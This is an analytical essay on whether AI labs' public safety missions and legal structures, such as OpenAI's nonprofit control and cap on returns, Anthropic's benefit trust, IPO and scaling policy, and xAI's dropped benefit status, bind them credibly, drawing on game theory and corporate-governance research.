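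David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little uncertainty about the other player can prevent this unravelling. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will cooperate for as long as its partner does, selfish players have reason to preserve that belief by cooperating. They do so for most of a long game, then defect near the end.

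Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) gives a reason to be wary of a record of honesty. In his model, the listener does not know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy, and an enemy may tell the truth for a long time so that the listener will believe a lie when the stakes are high. If trust is worth 2 units a year to an insincere lab that expects to need it for ten more years, the lab will break its word for any gain above 20. The prize for being first to build transformative AI could easily exceed the value of a lab's reputation, and the winner might no longer need that reputation.

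### One statement, several audiences

A lab's mission page has many readers. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a statement made publicly to two audiences can be credible even when neither would believe it in private. For example, whether or not a firm is doing well, it wants bond-raters to think it is and its union to think it isn't. If both hear the same statement, a lie that helps the firm with one hurts it with the other, so the firm may do best to tell the truth.

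The same reasoning applies to a lab that may be either cautious or fast. The numbers below are illustrative. Each is the lab's gain from telling one audience the truth instead of the opposite, so a negative number means the lab would rather lie.

| Audience | Gain from honesty if the lab is cautious | Gain from honesty if the lab is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded recruits | +5 | −3 |
| Customers who want new models soon | −3 | +5 |
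| Regulators | +2 | −3 |
| Rivals that speed up if they think the lab is cautious | −2 | +2 |
| Rivals that slow down if they think the lab is cautious | +2 | −2 |

A fast lab speaking only to recruits would call itself cautious, and a cautious lab speaking only to customers would call itself fast. If recruits and customers hear the same statement, honesty is worth +2 to either type of lab, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

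Regulators give a fast lab a reason to lie, because they go easier on a lab they believe to be cautious. With all three audiences listening, a cautious lab gains 4 from honesty but a fast lab loses 1. The fast lab therefore calls itself cautious too, and no audience can learn anything from the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call it subversion when the presence of one audience prevents honest communication with another.

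Adding rivals can make the statement more or less credible. If rivals would respond to caution by speeding up, the totals become +2 and +1, and the statement is credible again because a fast lab has a reason to admit that it is fast. If they would respond by slowing down, the totals are +6 and −3, and a fast lab has even more reason to pose as cautious. Rivals thus have most reason to doubt a safety mission when believing it would lead them to slow down. This is Aumann's problem again, and it makes a "race to the top" hard to start with words alone.

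A public statement also constrains a lab less if the lab can stress caution to recruits and speed to customers in separate conversations. But labs are sometimes more honest in private, since a lab may admit a weakness to a regulator only if its customers and rivals cannot hear.

### What happened after 181 chief executives signed a statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* issued by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. Since 1997 the Roundtable had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. The signers of the new statement promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well.

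Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for changes in more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had signed the statement, covering the next two years. Almost 100 of these companies updated their governance guidelines, but almost none changed the description of their purpose, and most of the updated guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders came first. Shareholders at 26 companies made proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said that signing did not require them to change how they treated other groups.

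Bebchuk and Tallarita also found no company that tied its directors' pay to a goal for employees, customers or communities, while directors commonly received much of their pay in stock. In terms of the duopoly example, these companies announced a weight on other people's welfare but did not change their directors' incentives. Fortune (2021) reported that the Business Roundtable strongly objected to the research and its method. Documents are an incomplete test, because a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines.

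In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared the conduct of 141 signatories with that of 3,961 other listed firms in 2018 and 2020. They weighted the other firms so that the two groups were similar in size, profitability and other financial features, and measured conduct by whether government agencies had penalised a firm for breaking federal rules.

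| Type of violation | Share of all firm-years with a violation | How much likelier signatories were to have one |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 54.3% | 21.2 percentage points |
| Labour | 37.8% | 14.3 percentage points |
| Environmental | 19.7% | 10.8 percentage points |

Signatories did not improve relative to the other firms after signing, and adding data from 2017 and 2021 did not change that result. Signatories also spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies. The weighting may have missed some differences between the groups, such as how often inspectors visit. Those differences could explain part of the gap in violations, but would less easily explain the lack of improvement after signing.

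Dammann and Lawrence reach a more favourable conclusion. In environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from the data company Refinitiv, signatories scored higher than other public companies on six of seven measures in 2019, and again in 2021. Signatories were also 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signing predicted later improvement only in the scores for communities and employees, and Dammann and Lawrence caution that the employee result is not very robust.

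The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also find that signatories have higher ESG scores, but they cite evidence that such scores reflect how much a company discloses rather than how well it complies with the law or limits emissions. Dammann and Lawrence reply that a signature is useful to investors who care about the scores, regardless of what the scores measure. But that does little to help a rival predict a company's conduct. The withdrawals from Russia are better evidence because they are actual decisions, though the effect is small, and well-known large companies may have faced more pressure to leave.

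Investors seem to have welcomed the statement. *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* (Glambosky, Jory and Ngo, 2023) found a positive market reaction for 163 listed signatories. Dammann and Lawrence also found one, but warn that it may be a statistical artefact, because share prices tend to move together. Even a real rise in share prices would not show that investors expected companies to keep their word, since good publicity can also be profitable.

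Some corporate talk does predict behaviour. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a study finding that companies that discussed environmental topics on calls with investors later released fewer toxic substances. They suggest that talk on these calls is more reliable partly because executives are often answering analysts' questions, which leaves less room for self-promotion. Labs' answers to informed questioners may likewise be better evidence of how they will behave than their mission pages.

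None of this research examined whether signatories' competitors changed their behaviour. At most, it supports the idea that signing reveals something about a company, and it provides little evidence that signing changed what companies did.

### Sincere aim, marketing or regulatory capture?

Critics have accused AI labs of using safety as marketing and of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials or rules meant to restrain them. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the example of U.S. airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

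Anthropic has attracted much of this criticism. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The next month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had misused its model, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a rival developer, accused people who wanted regulatory capture of "scaring everyone with dubious studies". Dario Amodei rejected the charge that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups. He said that start-ups were among its most important customers and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

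The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development and a plan to regulate the industry. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) wrote that the word "frontier" in this appeal "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

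A lab's call for regulation does not show whether the lab is sincere. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each lab earns 3 if a rule forces both to be careful and 1 if both are free to rush. Even labs that cared only about profit would want such a rule, because they could not trust each other's promises. Regulatory capture is the better explanation if the rule costs rivals more than it costs the lab that proposes it. The California law exempted small companies, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but an exemption based on revenue does not help a large rival that is slightly behind.

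The text of a proposed law is therefore more revealing than an essay in favour of one. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that it had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. He added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the terms bad and took the draft as a sign of what the company would settle for. The leak also made public a message that Anthropic had meant for a much smaller audience.

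Some evidence suggests that people at Anthropic believe what they say about the danger. Trent recounts that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned days before Amodei's essay and said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Trent treats such warnings as part of the product, but giving up a job at a leading lab is a sacrifice, so Coxon's resignation is better evidence of belief than a company slogan.

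A rival, though, cares less about whether the lab is sincere than about what it will do. A lab that adopted its mission as marketing may still keep it if customers would notice a breach and leave. A sincere lab may decide that the safest course is to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and so develop AI as fast as a profit-seeker would. It might also drop a pledge to pause if it expected its rivals to keep going, so the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, which critics can point to, does not settle whether Anthropic was sincere.

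## How AI labs have tried to bind themselves to their missions

A company that wants others to believe in its mission can choose a legal form that limits what its owners take out of the business. A nonprofit, for example, may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) that even a fairly selfish entrepreneur can gain by giving up the right to profits when customers cannot check the quality of what they are buying.

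Suppose families pay a nursing home in advance. They would pay 100 for good care, which costs 50 to provide, and 60 for poor care, which costs 30. The owner would feel guilty about providing poor care, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing 12. If she keeps all the profit, she skimps, because the 20 she saves outweighs the guilt. Families expect this and pay 60, which leaves her with 18 after the cost of care and her guilt. If the home is a nonprofit, she can spend the surplus only on things like a larger office, which are worth half as much to her as cash. The 20 saved by skimping is then worth only 10 to her, less than the guilt, so she provides good care. Families pay 100, and the surplus of 50 is worth 25 to her, more than the 18 she would get from a for-profit home.

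The nonprofit form reduces the temptation to skimp, but it can fail. She would still skimp if skimping saved more than 24. She would also skimp if a new structure let her enjoy 70 cents of each dollar instead of 50, because the saving of 20 would then be worth 14 to her.

A mission statement alone binds a company less. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), regard such statements as having little legal force. They also describe how a company can lose its principles even though most of its shareholders hold them. Suppose a bidder who plans to drop the mission offers 110 for shares worth 100. Each small shareholder knows that refusing will not stop the takeover, so they all sell. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter in 2022. He said Elon Musk had offered so much that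 the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by turning him down, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Elon Musk, one of its founders, put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing power than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff a share of the profits. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

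A cap that high matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, which is also when a race would be most tempting. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab's reason to hurry comes largely from the extra prize for commercial leadership, and a cap reduces how much of that prize investors can keep.

The cap was weak on all three tests of a commitment: who can see it, who can change it and who can enforce it. OpenAI announced the multiple for the first investors but not the full terms for later ones. Its managers and investors could both gain by loosening the cap, much as the firm and its workers in Dewatripont's model could by changing their contract. The nonprofit stood to lose from that, but its board included OpenAI's chief executive.

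In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI's capped-profit structure had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not with many strong AI companies. The restructuring that October replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The arrival of rivals thus gave the owner a reason to change the terms, whereas strategic delegation is meant to influence how rivals behave.

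Investors also gave OpenAI a financial reason to restructure. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, disclosed that it could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not do so by the end of the year.

OpenAI's description of its mission also changed. For years its tax filings described a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omitted that phrase and the word "safely". The new wording closely follows a sentence in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, so the omission of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change in priorities than it seems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Charter's next sentence, in which OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. The missing phrase about financial return matters more, because it described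 the commitment that Glaeser and Shleifer analysed.

### A board that used its power and lost

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to do so. The board controlled the company, and its independent members held no shares in it.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

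Schelling's agent could hold to a decision because nobody could reverse it. OpenAI's board formally had the power to make such a decision, but the staff could leave and take the company's value with them, and a board in charge of a company without staff would have protected very little. OpenAI had used profit shares to attract staff since 2019, and these gave them a reason to resist the nonprofit that was meant to restrain the company.

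The episode is an imperfect test of the safety mission. The directors cited Altman's lack of candour rather than a dangerous model, and staff may have acted out of loyalty to him or anger at how little the board explained. But the board would have faced the same obstacle if it had acted over safety.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which the nonprofit would have held shares in the business without controlling it. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general oversee charities and can go to court to stop one from giving away its assets too cheaply. They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions:

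- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps its power over the board of the business.
- On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the board of the business.
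- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety matters is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests. It works like the board's instruction to Schelling's house buyer, because directors have no authority to put profit ahead of safety, even if they want to. However, someone has to decide whether a question is about safety. Releasing a model a month sooner could easily count as a commercial matter, and nearly all the people deciding sit on both boards.

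Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a useful standard for powers like the committee's. Under it, any company that claims it can stop a model must name the person who decides, give the date the power took effect and a number that others can check, and provide evidence that someone has used or tested the power under independent observation. Otherwise, they write, the power is "a claim, not a fact". They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of models stopped.

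Among those who can enforce a lab's mission, the attorneys general come closest to the outsider the theory recommends. They hold no shares, so OpenAI cannot buy their consent with part of its profits. But they have other interests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented OpenAI's promise to stay in the state as one of the things he had secured, which suggests that a threat to leave could influence later talks.

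The corporate-law scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI needs a lot of capital. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

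### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

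The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, not law, Tom's Hardware reported.

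OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that it had kept its promises. The result shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI added a subsidiary in 2019, took larger investments over the next few years and removed the cap in 2025. A donor who sues after the first change may have little evidence of a breach, but waiting for more may mean missing the deadline to sue.

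Musk was also an awkward enforcer. He owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he sued to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. A competitor has the money and motive to look for breaches, which makes detection more likely. But it would benefit from disrupting OpenAI even without a breach, so its lawsuit is poor evidence of one.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's public purpose

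Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation, not a nonprofit, since its founding. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the aim as a legal design that could commit the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit.

Anthropic's purpose is in its charter, which anyone can read. The company has changed the wording at least once. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". The change made little practical difference, since neither version specifies how much weight the purpose gets. In the duopoly example, this means the charter shows that θ is above zero but not whether it is 0.01 or 1.

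Ending the company's benefit status would ordinarily take a proposal from the board and then a majority of the votes. Delaware required two-thirds until 2020.

A company's public benefit purpose is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, the people it is meant to benefit cannot sue if directors neglect it. Only stockholders can, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $88.91, Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, anyone with about 22,500 shares would qualify. A large fund could easily hold that many, but a fund that sues is more likely to want higher profits than more caution. Courts also defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. Public benefit status therefore does more to protect directors who put safety ahead of profit than to restrain those who put profit first.

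That kind of protection would still have helped Twitter's directors in Gadinis's example, because they could have considered more than the price. A rival can infer that shareholders will find it hard to force Anthropic to race, although the company's leaders may choose to.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* announced in 2023 that the Trust's five members would choose a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee, and serve renewable one-year terms, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

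The Trust's majority on Anthropic's seven-seat board depends on a director it cannot choose alone. The Associated Press reports that the Trust fills three seats and that a general shareholder vote, in which the founders have a majority, fills another three. The Trust also nominates the seventh director, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If the founders and the Trust disagreed about safety, each could count on the three directors it had chosen, and the seventh, whom both had accepted, would have the deciding vote.

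The Trust has also been slow to use its powers. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that the Trust had not replaced him by early October. The remaining six directors could split evenly, and the chief executive could then break the tie. The Trust's fourth director had joined only in April, so its directors appear to have held an actual majority for just a few weeks in the months before the stock-market listing.

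Critics had worried from the start about who could change the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's designers, who explained that, as a safeguard for investors, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The company and some long-standing stockholders could also enforce the trust agreement. Both rules give power over the Trust to people with money at stake. According to loops, Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October 2026, so outsiders could not judge how easily stockholders might use that power.

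The new charter of 2026 made the founders the more likely source of change. Their single voting share carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many shares Anthropic issues, and it lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. While the share exists, no outside bidder can buy control in the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, but the mission depends heavily on the founders' convictions.

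The founders must weigh those convictions against large fortunes. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November closing price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In the nursing-home example, an owner who kept only 20 cents of each dollar would value a saving of 20 at just 4, far less than the 12 at which she values a clear conscience. The pledge could have the same effect, but a pledge to donate later is only a promise unless someone can compel the gift. Even after donating, each founder would keep about $4 billion.

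Trustees also have limited power between board elections. Anthropic described the Trust in 2026 as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But Anthropic states in its share registration that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Under Anthropic's rules for amending its scaling policy, a published set of safety commitments, trustees had a right to be consulted, but approval was left to the board. Trustees who objected to a change could say so and later replace directors, but they could not veto it.

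The choice of trustees may matter as much as their powers. In late October 2026 they were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with such careers may well resist financial pressure, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge whether a model was dangerous.

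### What Anthropic told investors

A company that misleads investors in a share registration can face lawsuits and penalties, so these documents are better evidence than a mission page. Anthropic filed its registration in October 2026 and a final version in November. It told buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, and that its directors have a duty to the public purpose. Such warnings help protect the mission, because investors who bought after reading them will find it harder to complain that Anthropic sacrificed profit.

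The registration is less clear about how much profit Anthropic would sacrifice. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but wants other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry. It also tells investors that it plans to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. This plan gives rivals a more specific basis for predicting Anthropic's behaviour than the stated purpose does, and it implies that Anthropic will move quickly.

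Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote far less about the risks to everyone else. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because such a filing is meant to warn people who may buy the shares. A stronger complaint is that investors and the public both need to know what the company would do when their interests conflict, and neither can learn this from the word "balance".

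Anthropic also says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", so it has planned for the disappearance of both the founders' share and the Trust's share. Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports, so a hostile investor could not replace them all at once. Flexibility is sensible because Anthropic cannot foresee how AI will develop, but it weakens the commitment because rivals cannot tell in advance which circumstances Anthropic would accept as a reason to change.

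Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to the public might lead some investors to discount the shares. Anthropic nevertheless sold shares at $83 and kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale, according to Zinner. Investors may have thought that safety would be profitable, or expected Anthropic to set the mission aside whenever it became expensive, so their purchases don't show that they believed in the mission.

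### xAI's quiet change of status

Musk's xAI is the clearest example of a legal commitment that did not last. He founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a duty to consider society as well as its shareholders. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025.

The record was public throughout, but more than a year passed before it became news. As in *The Fragility of Commitment*, even the small effort of looking may have been enough to stop people from checking. Few expected the status to affect what the company did, so few had reason to look it up, and xAI faced no visible consequences for dropping it.

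CBS News notes that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June. xAI would now have to maintain any mission as part of a much larger business that also launches rockets and sells internet access. Musk could easily have escaped even xAI's original status, because he controlled the company and its other owners had invested for profit.

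### Which devices held when they were costly

The table shows who could see, change and enforce each device, and what happened to it once someone had a strong reason to weaken it.

| Device | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on returns | Everyone, in part | OpenAI and its investors, if the attorneys general do not object | The nonprofit and the attorneys general | Replaced by ordinary shares in 2025 |
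| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Everyone | The nonprofit's board, with oversight from the attorneys general | The attorneys general | Gave way to staff in 2023, but survived the 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic's benefit status | Everyone | The board and a majority of votes | Stockholders with enough shares | Survived the listing |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Everyone sees its board seats | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | The company and some stockholders | Survived the listing, but has not publicly opposed the founders |
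| xAI's benefit status | Anyone who checked the records | xAI's owners | xAI's owners | Dropped by May 2024 |

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI is the clearest case of a commitment device that held even though keeping it was costly. The company had announced a plan to end that control, and billions of dollars of investment depended on a restructuring. Control survived in 2025 because two officials who owned no shares could block the plan. The profit cap protected the same nonprofit but was removed in the same negotiation. In exchange, the Foundation received a 26% stake, which is worth a great deal but gives it a reason to want the share price to rise.

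Anthropic's commitment devices have been tested less. Investors accepted them, but the trustees and founders are not known to have disagreed over a profitable model. In February 2026, the company refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. The charter did not require this, so the refusal is evidence about the people in charge. It therefore resembles Schelling's insurance company more than his house buyer with fixed instructions, and rivals can expect similar refusals only as long as those people stay and keep their views.

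Employees could strengthen or weaken a lab's commitment to its mission. Safety-minded staff can threaten to resign if leaders abandon the mission, as OpenAI's staff threatened to resign when the board dismissed Altman. But labs pay staff partly in shares, and a public listing makes those shares easy to value and, after any waiting period, easy to sell. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's founders need employees' votes to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the deciding votes would come from people who might lose much of their savings if the trustees slowed the company down.

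Suppliers have a different kind of influence, which comes from spending commitments rather than votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but neither can vote on general matters. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. The total equals more than 13 years of sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was about $16.8 billion.

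These contracts pass the three tests better than any of the safety devices do. Rivals can read the totals in the registration, Anthropic cannot change the terms alone, and the suppliers can sue for payment and have a strong incentive to do so. Anthropic must therefore keep growing quickly to pay for capacity it has already ordered. A rival trying to predict whether Anthropic will hold back a profitable model can see exactly how much it owes its suppliers, but has no such figure for how much weight it gives its mission.

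## Missions and pledges that depend on what rivals do

A lab that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars can hold back more if its rivals do too. It may therefore prefer a conditional pledge, which depends on what rivals do, to an unconditional one, which applies whatever they do. A promise to pause if every competitor pauses is conditional, but a promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous still counts as unconditional here, because it doesn't depend on rivals' conduct.

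### How a mission can work like a promise to match

A mission can have the same effect as a conditional pledge without mentioning rivals. In Albuquerque and Cabral's clean-technology model, the new technology is cheap only if both firms adopt it. If General Motors were the only large American carmaker to switch to electric cars, for instance, there would be little investment in charging stations and better batteries.

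In the numerical illustration, no buyer will pay more than 1 for a unit. A unit costs about 0.29 to make with the old technology and about 0.13 with the clean technology if both firms adopt it. If only one firm adopts it, that firm's unit cost is above 0.65, the price its rival would charge as a monopolist. The adopter therefore sells nothing, and its rival takes the whole market.

The table shows one firm's profit in each case and the payoff its manager would maximise if the mission added 0.05 for using the clean technology.

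| | Profit | Profit plus mission |
|---|---|---|
| **Both firms adopt** | 1/12 (0.083) | 0.133 |
| **Only the rival adopts** | 1/8 (0.125) | 0.125 |
| **Neither adopts** | 1/18 (0.056) | 0.056 |
| **Only this firm adopts** | 0 | 0.050 |

A firm that seeks only profit keeps the old technology whatever its rival does. It earns 1/8 instead of 1/12 if the rival switches, and 1/18 instead of nothing if the rival doesn't. Two such firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they earn 1/18 each although they would earn 1/12 each if both switched.

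A firm with the mission, by contrast, adopts only if its rival does. If the rival adopts, the firm does better by adopting too (0.133 against 0.125). If the rival keeps the old technology, the firm does better by keeping it too (0.056 against 0.050).

The weight has to fall within a narrow range, between 1/24 (about 0.042) and 1/18 (about 0.056). Below that range, the firm would keep the old technology even if its rival switched. Above it, the firm would switch alone and lose all its customers. If the weight were 0.06, the rival's owner could earn 1/8 by seeking only profit and would have no reason to adopt a mission. At a weight of 0.05, the owner would earn only 1/18 that way, but could earn 1/12 by adopting the mission too.

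When both owners choose between profit alone and the mission with a weight of 0.05, the game has three equilibria:

- Neither firm has the mission, both keep the old technology, and each earns 1/18.
- Both firms have the mission, both adopt the clean technology, and each earns 1/12.
- Both firms have the mission, but each expects the other to keep the old technology, so both keep it and earn 1/18.

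When both firms have missions, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which each firm does best by matching the other. Albuquerque and Cabral consider the outcome with clean technology more reasonable than the one in which both missions fail, since both firms prefer it, but they accept that their model allows either.

Having one firm adopt the mission first can help, because the other's best reply is then to adopt it as well. The leader risks little, since it still earns 1/18 if the other refuses. A firm that led by switching technology would instead lose all its customers to a profit-seeking rival, which would keep the old technology.

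Albuquerque and Cabral caution in a footnote that, in real life, the leader will not adopt the clean technology until the follower shows the same interest, because adopting it sooner would put the leader out of the market. The leader therefore states its mission first but waits to act on it. An outsider cannot tell a waiting leader from a firm whose mission is empty, since both have an impressive statement and still use the old technology.

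The result also depends on how strongly each firm's choice affects the other. In another of their examples, customers judge a whole industry by its worst employer, so raising wages pays off only if both firms do it. AI labs may be in a similar position, because a disaster at one lab could turn the public against all of them. In a third example, two firms in a supply chain can each invest in staying open during a disruption. Each firm's investment makes the other's so much more valuable that an owner gains from adopting a modest mission whatever the other firm does, so neither firm needs to lead.

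### From a pledge to pause to a pledge to match

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began with a pledge that looked unconditional. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. In September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with the required safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

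The pledge had exceptions from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, trace how they grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 it widened the exception to allow itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

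Anthropic also changed smaller promises. In 2023, it promised to define warning-sign tests for the next safety level before training models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025, it dropped the general commitment to define each level's tests that far ahead, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* asked what a commitment means if a company can reverse it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for such changes. In May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

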